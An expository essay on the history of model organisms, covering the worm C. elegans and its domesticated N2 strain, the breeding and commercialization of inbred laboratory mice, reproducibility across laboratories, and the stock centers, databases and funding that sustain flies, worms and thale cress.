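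The worm's head was much harder to interpret. Most behavior depends on a ring of neurons there that are so heavily connected that a signal could get from almost any neuron to any other in a few steps. The photographs do not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. Neurons also release hormones that act on distant cells without a visible connection. A worm searching for food turns at unpredictable moments, so even a perfect diagram might let researchers predict only how often it will turn.

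Researchers can now measure signals between neurons directly. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues at Princeton activated single neurons with light and recorded how others responded, testing more than 23,000 pairs. The signals differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also communicate outside synapses. In 2025 Steven Cook, Oliver Hobert and their colleagues published a similar wiring diagram for the head of *Pristionchus pacificus*, a roundworm that eats other worms. They could match most of its neurons with those of *C. elegans* but found many differences in how the neurons connect. Such comparisons may show which connections matter for a particular behavior, although the two species separated at least 100 million years ago and differ in many other ways.

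### The genome

After finishing the lineage, Sulston began to map the worm's DNA. British and American laboratories then sequenced it together and in 1998 announced a nearly complete genome, the first for any animal. It had about 97 million DNA letters and just over 19,000 predicted genes. The work served as a pilot for the Human Genome Project and relied on DNA clones and mapping data that worm laboratories shared. *From Nematode to Nobel* (Ambros et al., 2025) gives such sharing much of the credit for the worm's rise as a model organism.

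A geneticist could now start with a gene, disable it and see which of the worm's known cells were affected. But the genome sequence, like most of the earlier work, was based on one strain that had been kept in the laboratory for years.

### How the standard worm lost its taste for company

That strain, N2, descends from worms that L. N. Staniland collected from mushroom compost near Bristol in 1951. Brenner founded N2 from a single hermaphrodite and fed the worms *E. coli* B, the standard strain in phage research. Sulston later found a way to freeze worms alive, which stops them from evolving. By then N2 had passed through many generations in culture, with plenty of time for mutations to spread.

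N2 worms scatter across a layer of bacteria and feed alone. Worms of many other strains clump together at the edge, where the bacteria are thickest. In 1998 Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann traced the difference to a gene called *npr-1*, which encodes a receptor on nerve cells. At position 215 of the receptor, N2 has the amino acid valine, while the clumping strains have phenylalanine. Biologists took this for a natural difference between "solitary" and "social" worms, and *Select Neuropeptides and their G-Protein Coupled Receptors* (2012) still called both versions natural.

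A sister line, LSJ1, showed that the solitary version arose in the laboratory. LSJ1 descends from the same Bristol worms as N2, but researchers kept it in liquid without bacteria. It has the *npr-1* version found in wild worms, so the gene must have changed in N2's ancestors after the two lines separated. *Whole Genome Sequencing Highlights Genetic Changes Associated with Laboratory Domestication* (2010) reported that after an hour on a layer of bacteria, nearly 90 percent of LSJ1 worms were at the edge, compared with 32 percent of N2. More than a quarter of LSJ1 worms were in groups, compared with fewer than 5 percent of N2.

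Worms clump more to avoid high oxygen than to be near other worms. Air contains about 21 percent oxygen, and wild worms prefer less. Bacteria use up oxygen where they grow thickly, and *A Distributed Chemosensory Circuit for Oxygen Preference in C. elegans* (2006) suggests that worms in a clump lower it further. N2's version of the receptor makes worms largely ignore oxygen while feeding. Biologists had therefore mistaken both solitary feeding and this indifference to oxygen for natural behaviors.

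The gene also affected research unrelated to social behavior. *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1 is a Major Determinant* (2014) compared N2 with a strain from Hawaii and linked the gene to differences in body size, number of offspring and survival when exposed to harmful bacteria. At 10 percent oxygen, the Hawaiian worms spread out as N2 does. An immunologist who compared the strains in ordinary air might mistake a difference in where they feed for a difference in their immune defenses. *Synergism between soluble guanylate cyclase signaling and neuropeptides extends lifespan* found that N2 worms had slightly shorter lives than worms with *npr-1* disabled.

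There is little reason to think this mutation distorted the cell lineage or the work on cell death. It mostly harmed studies of behavior and of traits that depend on behavior. The old labels persist. *On collective behavior in C. elegans* (2025) contrasts solitary N2 worms with social *npr-1* mutants, although in this respect the "mutants" behave more like worms in nature than the "wild type" does.

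### Worms from rotting fruit

Frézal and Félix (2015) report in *C. elegans outside the Petri dish* that the worm lives mainly in rotting fruit and plant stems. Biologists long called it a soil worm, although they seldom found it in soil. It multiplies quickly while bacteria are plentiful. When the bacteria run out, its young become dormant dauer larvae, which travel on snails, slugs and woodlice. This dormant form, which spoiled Thomson's first pictures, is therefore central to how the worm lives. In the wild, *C. elegans* also meets viruses, fungi and other parasites that are absent from a clean plate of *E. coli*.

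Collectors had looked for wild strains before this. *Isolation, identification and characterization of some strains of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports 93 strains from soil and decaying matter in Québec, which the researchers identified partly by mating them with N2. In a preliminary test, six of the strains differed in their sensitivity to four toxic chemicals, a variation that could not have been found by studying N2 alone.

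Later surveys studied wild variation for its own sake. In 2012 Erik Andersen and his colleagues reported that strains from distant parts of the world share long, nearly identical stretches of chromosome, apparently because a few successful versions spread recently. Strains from Hawaii proved much more varied. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center distributes N2 and thousands of mutants, but it now directs people who want wild strains with verified genome sequences to a separate collection, the Caenorhabditis Natural Diversity Resource.

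## How inbreeding and mass production made the standard mouse

Brenner could produce nearly uniform worms in about five weeks because *C. elegans* fertilizes itself. Mice cannot do this, so a geneticist who wanted uniform mice had to mate brothers with sisters for about twenty generations, which takes nearly four years. Most laboratories preferred to buy mice that were already inbred. In *Making Mice*, Rader (2004) follows the standard mouse from hobby breeders to the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, which sold inbred mice by the thousand, and then to the research system that grew up around the NIH.

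### Fancy mice and the first inbred strain

Hobbyists in Asia and England had bred mice for unusual coats and behavior for centuries. Abbie Lathrop, who raised these "fancy" mice on a farm in Granby, Massachusetts, also sold them to laboratories, and Castle began buying them for his work at Harvard in 1902. Fanciers often mated related animals to preserve a coat color. As Rader explains in Smithsonian magazine's *The History of Breeding Mice for Science Begins With a Woman*, geneticists soon realized that the mice they were getting were partly inbred.

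Clarence Cook Little began studying the inheritance of coat color under Castle in 1907, while an undergraduate. According to a Jackson Laboratory history, in 1909 he obtained a pair of mice that carried the recessive color genes dilution, brown and nonagouti. He mated their descendants brother to sister for more than twenty generations, choosing vigorous animals each time. Geneticists now call this strain DBA, after the three genes.

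Little also wanted to study cancer. Researchers had known since 1889 that a tumor from one mouse could grow in another, but the grafts often failed in mice of mixed ancestry for no obvious reason. The Cancer Research Institute's *Birth of the Lab Mouse* compares the problem to Mendel's. Mendel had started with pea plants that bred true, and cancer geneticists needed true-breeding mice before they could interpret a cross.

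Clarence Little later started more strains at Cold Spring Harbor. He mated two of Lathrop's females, numbers 57 and 58, to the same male. The descendants of number 57 became C57BL, whose "Black 6" branch is now the most widely used laboratory mouse.

In an essay in Cabinet, Rader calls Jackson's mice the first standardized scientific mammals, but the Wistar Institute's standardized rats came earlier. Helen Dean King was inbreeding rats there at about the time Little began the DBA mouse strain.

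### What twenty generations of inbreeding do

Geneticists measure inbreeding with a coefficient, F, the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in one of the line's founders. Two such copies are identical unless one has mutated.

In a brother-sister line, each mouse has two grandparents instead of four. To find F for generation t, take one gene in one mouse and trace its two copies back to those grandparents:

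- In a quarter of cases, both copies come from the same copy in the same grandparent, so they match.
- In another quarter, they come from the two different copies in one grandparent. These match with probability F(t−2), because the grandparent belongs to generation t−2.
- In the remaining half, they come from different grandparents. The mouse's parents each received one copy from each grandparent, so the probability of a match is the parents' own coefficient, F(t−1).

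Adding the three cases gives the formula:

F(t) = [1 + 2F(t−1) + F(t−2)] / 4

If the founders are unrelated and not inbred, F starts at zero and rises as follows:

| Generations of brother-sister mating | F | Original variation left within a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.672 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.886 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.986 | 1.4% |

Suppose a mouse from the founding stock typically has two different versions of 1,000 genes. After twenty generations of inbreeding, its descendants would have two different versions of about 14. Geneticists usually treat twenty generations as the threshold for an inbred strain. A mouse line needs about 33 generations to become as uniform as Brenner's worms did in ten.

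Mice in an inbred line come to resemble each other because each gene eventually has only one version left in the line. Chance largely determines which version remains, so two lines from the same parents can end up quite different, and a uniform strain does not represent the typical mouse.

The formula holds only if breeders choose pairs at random and no new mutations arise. Little chose vigorous animals, which would have slowed the loss of variation in any genes for which mice with two different versions were more vigorous. Inbreeding also gives more mice two copies of harmful recessive genes, so many attempted lines die out.

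### Ten cents a mouse

In 1925 Little became president of the University of Michigan. He spent his summers in Maine, where he met wealthy Detroit businessmen, including Roscoe Jackson, president of the Hudson Motor Car Company. Little later wrote that Jackson saw inbred mice as a way to add "efficiency, accuracy, and repeatability" to biology. After Little resigned from Michigan, Jackson and his associates pledged more than $70,000 a year for three years, and Little founded a laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine, in 1929. The laboratory was named for Jackson, who had died.

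The stock market crashed two weeks before the laboratory officially opened, and the Detroit donors withdrew almost all their support. In 1933 Little began selling mice to cover the deficit. His first catalog offered ten stocks at ten cents a mouse plus delivery, with a refund for any mouse that arrived dead. It listed each stock's known genes, number of inbred generations and tumor rate.

Rader argues in her Cabinet essay that this changed what the laboratory was breeding for. Little's own research required mice with stable, known genes, but customers wanted mice that developed tumors at a predictable rate. The staff therefore developed strains they did not need themselves. About 90 percent of C3H mice developed breast tumors, compared with 13 percent of CBA mice. The lung tumor rate was 80 to 85 percent in strain A and 8 percent in strain X.

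Researchers could run much smaller experiments with strains that had high tumor rates. Suppose a treatment prevents half of all breast tumors. With twenty C3H mice in each group, a researcher would expect about 18 tumors without treatment and 9 with it. With CBA mice, the expected numbers would be about 3 and 1, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Federal money then enlarged the market. Little testified to Congress in 1937, the year it created the National Cancer Institute, and one of the institute's first grants subsidized Jackson's mouse production for three years. The Rockefeller Foundation added $40,000 for the expansion. Jackson distributed 110,000 mice in 1939 and sold more than a quarter of a million in 1953. Jackson Laboratory's *Our History* recounts that after a forest fire destroyed most of its colonies in 1947, researchers elsewhere sent back breeding pairs, which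 restored all but one strain.

Rader concludes that people engineered the mouse's suitability for research instead of simply finding it in nature. The history of the rat supports her. Rats also breed quickly and became a standard research animal before mice did, yet *Why mice?* (Pond, 2025) reports that 60 percent of animal procedures in the United Kingdom in 2023 involved mice, compared with 10 percent for rats. Biology still explains part of this gap. Mice are smaller and cheaper to keep, and researchers learned to alter chosen genes in them long before they could easily do so in rats.

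Little's success also affected what people thought cancer research should study. Davies (2013) notes in *Mobilising experimental life* that Little campaigned for genetics while playing down environmental causes of cancer, including smoking. In 1954 he became scientific director of a research committee funded by tobacco companies.

### Grafts, milk and disabled genes

Inbred mice let geneticists work out why tumor grafting had given unpredictable results. A mouse accepts a graft from its own strain but usually rejects one from another strain. First-generation hybrids of two strains accept grafts from both, because they carry every version of the relevant genes found in either parent.

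Researchers can estimate how many genes are involved from the proportion of second-generation mice that accept a graft from one of the original strains. A mouse accepts the graft only if it inherited at least one copy of that strain's version of every relevant gene. The chance is 3/4 for each gene, so if n unlinked genes differ between the strains, the proportion that accept is (3/4)ⁿ, which is 75 percent for one gene and about 6 percent for ten. Little proposed in 1914 that several genes were responsible, which explained why acceptance could be so rare and still follow Mendel's rules.

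George Snell, at the Jackson Laboratory, separated these genes by breeding mice that matched a standard strain everywhere except near a single gene for graft rejection. He and the British pathologist Peter Gorer studied the most powerful group, H-2. Humans have a similar group, HLA, which doctors consider when they match organ donors to patients. Snell shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1980.

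Jackson's staff crossed a mouse strain that had a high rate of breast cancer with one that had a low rate, using mothers from each strain in turn, so that the daughters had the same combination of chromosomes either way. The daughters of high-cancer mothers still developed many more tumors. In 1936 John Bittner reported that newborn mice from a high-cancer strain went on to develop far fewer tumors if females from a low-cancer strain nursed them. The high-cancer mothers' milk carried what later proved to be a virus. A tumor rate that looked like a genetic property of the strain was therefore partly due to infection. Researchers could hardly have separated the effects of genes and infection in mice of mixed ancestry.

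From the late 1980s, researchers could also disable a chosen gene, producing a knockout mouse. They first alter the gene in embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue, then inject these cells into an early embryo and implant it in a female. The resulting mouse has both altered and unaltered cells. If some of its sperm or eggs carry the change, breeders can produce descendants that lack the working gene in every cell.

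Researchers use inbred strains so that a knockout mouse and the ordinary mouse it is compared with should differ only in the disabled gene. But most early stem cells came from a strain called 129, and researchers often crossed the resulting mice with another strain, Black 6. Each further cross to Black 6 halves the unlinked 129 DNA on average, but 129 DNA close to the disabled gene tends to stay with it because crossing over rarely separates them. A neighboring 129 gene can therefore cause a difference that researchers attribute to the knockout.

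*Arguably Big Biology* (Davies 2013) describes how the Knockout Mouse Project, an effort to disable every mouse gene, chose Black 6 over strain 129. Strain 129 bred slowly, had known brain abnormalities and had a complicated ancestry. Black 6 bred better and was more familiar. Nobody knew at the start whether its stem cells would work well enough, but they did. However, Black 6 mice lose their hearing early and may have behavioral peculiarities. One researcher warned Davies of "Black6 blinkers", meaning that biologists might miss findings that appear only in other strains.

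### When one strain becomes two

Brother-sister mating removes existing variation but does not stop new mutations. A mouse is born with perhaps 20 to 30 new changes to single DNA letters, most of them harmless. In a line bred from one pair per generation, each new mutation starts on one of four chromosome copies, so it has about a one in four chance of eventually replacing the original. Because both mice in the pair carry new mutations, the line permanently acquires roughly a dozen changes per generation. If two laboratories breed the same strain separately, each line accumulates a different set.

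Davies writes in *Mobilising experimental life* that researchers regard two populations of a strain as different substrains once they have been bred apart for ten generations, or about two years at ten weeks per generation. Laboratories can limit genetic drift by regularly replacing their breeding animals with mice from the original supplier.

The best-known case involves C57BL/6J, the Jackson Laboratory's version of Black 6, and C57BL/6N, which descends from mice the NIH received from Jackson in 1951. The 6J line lost part of the *Nnt* gene, and its mice control their blood sugar less well. The 6N line acquired a mutation in *Crb1* that damages the retina and another in *Cyfip2* that weakens its response to cocaine. The Knockout Mouse Project used stem cells from 6N, so a researcher comparing one of its mice with an ordinary 6J mouse might blame the disabled gene for an eye defect that all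 6N mice share.

Animal technicians also have to decide what to do when mice depart from the standard. Davies describes technicians at Jackson who noticed obese mice sleeping upright on their hind legs. A biologist who had just been diagnosed with sleep apnea suspected the mice had something similar, and the laboratory began studying them. Technicians elsewhere found litters in cages where they thought no mating had occurred. They suggested escaped males, delayed pregnancies and unusually early maturity as explanations, but those Davies asked had killed the litters without finding out the cause. Both decisions were reasonable, but discarding unexplained mice helps keep a strain uniform partly because nobody then investigates why it varies.

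### The same mice in three laboratories

Inbreeding can make mice genetically alike, but it does not standardize their cages, food or handlers. In 1999 John Crabbe in Portland, Oregon, Douglas Wahlsten in Edmonton and Bruce Dudek in Albany tested how much such differences mattered by giving several inbred strains and one knockout the same six behavioral tests at the same time. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* (2012) reports that, to match conditions, they had mice shipped on the same day from the same supplier, and the experimenters even wore the same kind of gloves.

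*Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999) reports large differences between strains in every test. But mice also behaved differently from one laboratory to another, and in some tests the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory.

The last result matters most. Suppose strain A scores 100 and strain B scores 60 in one laboratory, and they score 150 and 110 in another. The second laboratory's mice are more active, but both laboratories find a difference of 40. If the second laboratory instead records 150 and 140, the two laboratories disagree about the size of the genetic effect. Statisticians call this an interaction between genes and environment. In a later account for the National Academies, Crabbe stressed that such interactions occur even when nobody can identify the environmental cause.

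MacKay and Anholt (2007) discuss a later study in which Wahlsten and his colleagues found that many strain differences held up across laboratories and over several decades. The interactions were common but usually smaller than the main effects, averaging 17 percent of their size for general activity and 18 percent for preference for alcohol. A large difference between two strains will probably appear again in another laboratory, but a small effect of disabling one gene may not.

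### Whether to make the mice less alike

In 2000, the Swiss behavioral biologist Hanno Würbel argued that laboratories misunderstood what standardization could do, and he called this error the "standardization fallacy". Uniform animals and conditions reduce variation within an experiment, so researchers can detect an effect with fewer mice. But each laboratory standardizes its own conditions, so a precise result may be true only there.

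A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that a treatment's real effect varies between laboratories. If σ is the standard deviation among mice within a group and n is the number of mice in each group, then:

variance of a laboratory's result = variance of the real effect between laboratories + 2σ²/n

Uniform mice reduce only the second term. A single laboratory also cannot see the first term, because it has no other laboratory to compare itself with. The table assumes 12 mice per group, a standard deviation of 4 points between laboratories, and a standard deviation within groups of 10 points for varied mice and 5 for uniform ones:

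| | Varied mice | Uniform mice |
|---|---|---|
| Error that a laboratory calculates | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Actual spread of results between laboratories | 5.7 | 4.5 |

Uniform mice still give better results in this example because the actual spread is smaller. But the laboratory that uses them underestimates its error by more than half, so it is more likely to publish a confident claim that others cannot reproduce. Würbel goes further and argues that strict standardization can make laboratories' results more idiosyncratic. That would increase the first term as well, but the model can't be used to determine whether it happens.

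Würbel, Helene Richter and others proposed deliberately varying conditions within each experiment, which they call systematic heterogenization. In an early test, Richter and her colleagues regrouped mice from existing experiments into more uniform and more varied samples, and found that the varied samples gave more consistent results. Trials designed for the purpose have been less encouraging:

- Richter and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, varied the mice's ages and the objects in their cages. Across six laboratories, results tended to become more reproducible, but the improvement was too small to make up for the large differences between laboratories.
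- Bodden and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data*, found that differences between two strains depended on the time of day. Including two testing times improved reproducibility, but in a simulation based on their data, not in separate laboratories.
- Von Kortzfleisch and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, had either one or three people test the mice in each of three laboratories. Using three people did not make the results more reproducible.

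The model suggests this is because deliberate variation helps only if it covers the factors that make results differ between laboratories, and in the 2022 trial, experimenters varied less than laboratories did. For most measurements, between 41 and 72 percent of the variation remained unexplained, even though the mice came from inbred strains.

Others reply that laboratories should all use the same protocol. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (2025) cites a study of drug effects in mice in which a shared protocol substantially reduced differences between laboratories. This is compatible with Würbel's argument, which is mainly about laboratories that each standardize on their own. But the article also reports that some treatments affected insects differently across laboratories even under a shared protocol, much as Crabbe had found in mice.

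Researchers face a similar choice with gut bacteria. Mice from different suppliers carry different bacteria, which can change the result of an experiment. *Reducing versus Embracing Variation as Strategies for Reproducibility* (2020) discusses a proposal to give laboratory mice a standard set. This would remove one source of disagreement, but researchers might then discover effects that occur only in mice with those bacteria.

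Dividing an experiment among several laboratories deals with the problem more directly. If four laboratories share the 12 uniform mice per group in the example above, the spread of the combined result falls from 4.5 to 2.9 points without extra animals. Bernhard Voelkl, Würbel and their colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from simulations based on 440 animal studies of stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Researchers without partners can split an experiment into small batches and test them weeks apart. When von Kortzfleisch and her colleagues tried this in 2020, it improved reproducibility in about half of their comparisons between strains.

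## The stocks, databases, sharing rules and money that keep an organism standard

Breeding can make an organism uniform, but the organism stays standard only while people keep the strains alive, record what others have learned about them and send them to other laboratories. Clarence Cook Little paid for this work by selling mice. Most other research communities relied on public grants and an understanding that researchers would share what the grants had paid for. In *How Organisms Represent*, Ankeny and Leonelli call such an arrangement a repertoire, meaning the combination of skills, habits, materials, institutions and ideas that a community uses repeatedly to run its research, attract funding and train newcomers.

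### How the parts support one another

In their 2020 book, Ankeny and Leonelli sort the parts of the model organism repertoire into three groups. Some are traits of the organism, such as fast breeding, a small genome and a good supply of standard strains. Others belong to the community: stock centers, databases, regular conferences, a habit of free exchange, long-term government funding and leaders who know how to raise it. The rest lie outside the community. Universities must be willing to hire people and build facilities for the work, intellectual property rules must allow strains and data to circulate, and governments must believe that basic molecular research leads to new medicines and crops.

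A stock center keeps strains alive and mails them to laboratories. Database curators read new papers and record, gene by gene, what each mutant looks like and who has it. Suppose a geneticist wants to study a fly gene and finds in the database that someone has already made a mutant. She can order it instead of spending months making her own. Later she deposits her new strains and curators add her results, so the next person has less to do. Each new user also strengthens the case for renewing the stock center's and database's grants.

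Ankeny and Leonelli argue that stocks, databases, sharing rules and money could hardly work separately. The fly workers' moral economy relied on letters and personal acquaintance, but by the 1990s conferences on flies, worms and thale cress drew thousands of people. Databases let researchers find and share results without knowing one another. The plant biologist Sue Rhee called this attitude "share and survive", in contrast to "publish or perish". Sharing also depended on funders. The early worm researchers could circulate unfinished results in a newsletter partly because the Medical Research Council did not press them to publish quickly.

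Fly stocks show what happens when funding runs short. Laboratories cannot routinely freeze flies as they freeze worms and bacteria, so a stock center has to move every strain to fresh food every few weeks, whether or not anybody orders it. Some fly centers ran out of money and closed in the 1990s. After fly researchers lobbied for help, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of non-medical research, joined the NIH in supporting one of the remaining centers, and users began to pay part of the cost.

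### The botanical Drosophila

Thale cress, or *Arabidopsis thaliana*, is a small weed of the mustard family with no commercial value. It completes its life cycle in about six weeks, fertilizes itself and can produce thousands of seeds. The German botanist Friedrich Laibach counted its five pairs of chromosomes in 1907 and proposed it for genetics research in 1943. His student Erna Reinholz produced mutants with X-rays, and supporters promoted the plant as a botanical counterpart to *Drosophila*. The strains Laibach gathered from many places still form the core of the stock collections.

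Few botanists followed him. Much of the money for plant genetics came from agriculture and went to crops such as maize. The geneticist George Rédei kept working on *Arabidopsis* at the University of Missouri, where he selected a line he named Columbia, after the university's home town. He and others could cause mutations with X-rays and chemicals, but they had no practical way to find the altered DNA. In the 1970s many plant biologists preferred tobacco and petunia because they could grow whole plants from single cells of those species.

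Chris and Shauna Somerville took up *Arabidopsis* in the late 1970s to study how plants handle carbon dioxide. They looked for mutants that grew in air with added carbon dioxide but became sick in ordinary air, much as Beadle and Tatum had looked for molds that grew only with added nutrients. In the 1980s, Elliot Meyerowitz's laboratory at Caltech found that the plant had an unusually small genome, so researchers had less DNA to search for any one gene.

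Researchers can make mutant plants with the soil bacterium *Agrobacterium*, which inserts a piece of its own DNA into plant cells. The inserted DNA usually disables any gene it lands in, and because researchers know its sequence, they can use it to find that gene. In 1987 Kenneth Feldmann and David Marks reported that they could do this by soaking germinating *Arabidopsis* seeds in the bacteria, without growing plants from single cells.

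The plant's supporters organized at the same time. Ankeny and Leonelli report that, from the start of molecular work on the plant, Rédei and the Somervilles insisted on sharing results before publication. Researchers from several countries set up a steering committee and agreed on strategies for approaching funders, including the NSF and the European Commission. Two linked stock centers, one in Britain and one in the United States, distributed seeds. An international group published the genome of the Columbia line in 2000, and the database TAIR (The Arabidopsis Information Resource) opened the same year.

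By 2003 a group led by the Salk Institute in California had located more than 88,000 insertions, which hit over 21,700 of the plant's genes. A biologist could look up one of those genes, order seeds with that gene disrupted and start an experiment within weeks. Rédei would have needed years to produce and identify such a mutant, if he could have done it at all.

The plant's biology was the same in 1950, when biologists neglected it, as in 1990, when many studied it, so its natural advantages cannot explain the change. It is harder to say which of the other factors mattered most, because the technique, the money and the organization all arrived within about ten years. The plant's small genome helped attract funding for sequencing, and that funding paid for more mutants.

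### Incomplete repertoires

The African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, started with a better supply than *Arabidopsis*. A hormone in a pregnant woman's urine makes the female frog lay eggs, so hospitals used the animals for pregnancy tests in the middle of the twentieth century. Embryologists could also use hormones to get eggs all year round. American researchers had mostly used the leopard frog, *Rana pipiens*, which they could not breed in captivity or keep healthy for more than a few months.

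But *X. laevis* was a poor animal for genetics because it breeds slowly and has four sets of chromosomes instead of two. Many of its genes therefore exist in two similar versions, and when a researcher disables one, the other may hide the effect. Frog biologists could share eggs and methods, but they could not easily build a large collection of mutants like the ones that drew people to flies. According to Ankeny and Leonelli, genetic work became more practical only when researchers turned to a frog with two sets of chromosomes, sequenced several *Xenopus* genomes and learned to edit genes directly. The NIH had put *Xenopus* on its list well before all this was in place.

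Planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small fragment, fall short in a different way. Biologists choose them mainly to study regeneration and stem cells, so nobody expects one planarian strain to unite the work of geneticists, physiologists and neuroscientists. The older model organisms benefited from heavy government spending on genome sequencing in the 1990s and early 2000s. Ankeny and Leonelli think funding on that scale is unlikely to return, and they doubt that most newly promoted organisms will ever acquire a full repertoire.

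The mouse does not fit Ankeny and Leonelli's account well, as they acknowledge. Scientists often buy mouse strains instead of exchanging them, stocks are scattered among many institutions, and companies with an interest in new drugs restrict access to data. If the most popular model organism can succeed without much of this sharing, sharing cannot be necessary for popularity. Sharing may matter most for organisms that have no medical market to fund them. Ankeny and Leonelli also built their list largely from organisms that succeeded, and some items on it, such as large databases, may be results of success as much as causes.

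### Why newcomers choose what others use

A young biologist choosing an organism sees the repertoire as a way to save time and money. In *How to choose your research organism*, Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues (2020) identified twenty criteria biologists use to make this choice. They started with more than 160 articles that cite Krogh's principle, then added interviews and laboratory observation. The criteria fall into five clusters: access to the organism and the phenomenon, ease of experimenting on it, existing knowledge, costs and support, and future promise.

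By a rough count, about half of the twenty improve as more people work on an organism. The clearest cases are these:

| Criterion | What earlier users have already done |
|---|---|
| Ease of supply | Set up stock centers that send out strains |
| Methods and techniques | Worked out food, containers and ways to alter genes |
| Training | Written manuals and taught people who can teach others |
| Information | Built databases and newsletters |
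| Institutional support | Persuaded universities to build suitable facilities |
| Community support | Organized conferences and found colleagues who can judge the work |

As an organism becomes standard, its main disadvantage is that it offers less novelty. A biologist who picks a little-used species has a better chance of finding something unexpected but has to do the groundwork alone. Stefania Castagnetti, who works on one such species, said that "for each animal, we have to start all over again." She described having to find out when her animals breed, how to get mature eggs and how to hold an embryo still for filming.

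Cost also favors standard organisms, although cost differences partly reflect biology. In 2019 the University of Michigan charged its researchers $0.44 a day to keep a mouse and $17.42 to keep a pig, about forty times as much. A new professor at a university with a mouse facility therefore has a financial reason to use mice, even for a question that might be better studied in pigs.

Dietrich and colleagues note that one criterion can rule an organism out, as ethics often rules out primates, and that several can reinforce one another, so they don't treat the choice as a sum of scores. For example, a university that expects to profit from a discovery may offer more space for the work, which makes the organism more attractive. They also caution that published explanations of these choices may be tidier than the original decisions. Even without a bias toward the fly, most newcomers will end up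 with it if each prefers the organism that will produce results soonest.

### What users take on with the strains

Leonelli and Ankeny (2013), in *What makes a model organism?*, argue that researchers who want to use these resources well also commit themselves to the assumptions behind them. In their 2020 book, they describe the resulting view of organisms as genetically conserved (sharing genes that work alike across species), placeless and highly standardized. "Placeless" means biologists can study the organism without regard to where it lives, as long as laboratory conditions stay constant.

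According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Leonelli's work, biologists standardize *Arabidopsis* by settling on one kind of plant and supplying the instructions and materials to grow it the same way anywhere in the world. These standard conditions affect what gets recorded. Suppose a gene helps the plant survive drought. In a well-watered growth chamber, a plant without the gene may look normal, and a curator will record a mutant with no visible defect. An ecologist who later searches the database for genes that matter in dry soil may miss that gene. Ankeny and Leonelli think such practices make it harder to use the results in research on climate, soil and ecosystems.

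Ankeny and Leonelli extend the argument to researchers who borrow only a tool. After the discovery of the homeobox, biologists used the fly sequence as a probe to find related genes in other animals. Ankeny and Leonelli argue that the fly still represented other species in this work, though it might seem only to have supplied a piece of DNA. In their view, biologists looked for the genes elsewhere because they already treated the fly as a guide to other species, and they also adopted fly research's emphasis on genes over environment.

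Shared resources seem to shape researchers' habits, but users can escape those habits. In 2016 an international consortium reported the genomes of more than a thousand wild *Arabidopsis* lines, which it had compared with the standard Columbia sequence. Biologists have used these lines to study how the plant adapts to the climates where it grows. The shared resources make some questions much easier to study than others, but a determined researcher can still use them for the harder ones.

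### Do model organisms win more grants?

Many biologists believed that the NIH favored the organisms on its list. In July 2016 its director, Francis Collins, presented figures on R01 grants, the agency's standard award for a single research project. The main finding was that since 2008, proposals on flies, worms, zebrafish and *Xenopus* had won awards at a higher rate than R01 proposals overall (Genes to Genomes, *Collins reports model organism funding at TAGC16*, 2016).

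Model organism researchers could have done better in this comparison simply because they applied to an institute with a higher award rate, a weakness noted in the same report. Award rates differ greatly among NIH institutes. In 2015, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds a large share of model organism research, made awards to 29.6 percent of applicants, while the National Cancer Institute made awards to 13 percent.

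NIGMS (2018) later largely removed this problem by publishing figures for its own applicants. For comparison, its staff picked seventeen organisms that seldom appear in applications, including the lamprey, the sea urchin and the zebra finch.

| R01 applications to NIGMS, 2008–2015 | Applications | Awards | Award rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisms and topics | 28,429 | 6,513 | 22.9% |
| Fly, *Xenopus* and zebrafish | 2,701 | 704 | 26.1% |
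| Seventeen rare organisms | 152 | 31 | 20.4% |

The three popular organisms had an advantage of about three percentage points over the whole pool, too large a gap to attribute to chance with this many applications. NIGMS found no significant difference between the rare organisms and either other group. But the rare organisms had only 152 applications, so their underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 27 percent, which is consistent with a serious disadvantage or with none.

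Even the clear difference does not prove that reviewers prefer flies. Applicants who can order strains and look up earlier results may write stronger proposals with more preliminary data, as one would expect from the repertoire. The figures also leave out biologists who never applied because they expected to be rejected.

Fly researchers thought they were the ones losing out. A 2015 analysis had suggested that NIH support for their work was declining, which could happen despite a high award rate if fewer of them were applying. In the month of Collins's talk, *Perceived bias in NIH grant reviews* (Bilder, Chisholm and Mullins, 2016) asked fly, worm and zebrafish researchers to send in quotations from reviews that showed bias. *Publication Trends in Model Organism Research* (Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen, 2014) counted papers and found that a place on the NIH list did not guarantee growth.

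### When the money stops

Bellen, Hubbard and colleagues write that most model organism research would be impossible without stock centers and databases. The databases, which thousands of experiments rely on, have depended on a few large grants separate from those that pay for the experiments. The National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the NIH, has paid for most of the databases.

In 2016 that institute was spending $17.6 million a year on five model organism databases. BioEd Online's *Funding for model organism databases in trouble* reported that the institute planned to cut this by 30 to 40 percent, starting in 2017. An open letter of protest, reprinted in Genes to Genomes' *Support model organism database funding*, put NIH spending on grants centered on model organisms at more than $5 billion a year. On these figures, the five databases cost about 35 cents for every $100 of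 research. More than 11,000 people had signed the letter by the time Collins gave his talk.

The institute also told the databases to combine. In September 2016 it set up the Alliance of Genome Resources to bring six of them together with the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. Merging should save money on software and let users search several species at once. It is less likely to save much on curators, who need to know the organism whose papers they read. According to the American Society for Cell Biology, the existing databases began to lose funding while the Alliance was still being built, and the NIH's 2020 budget request included a 14.5 percent cut to the program that supported the Alliance itself.

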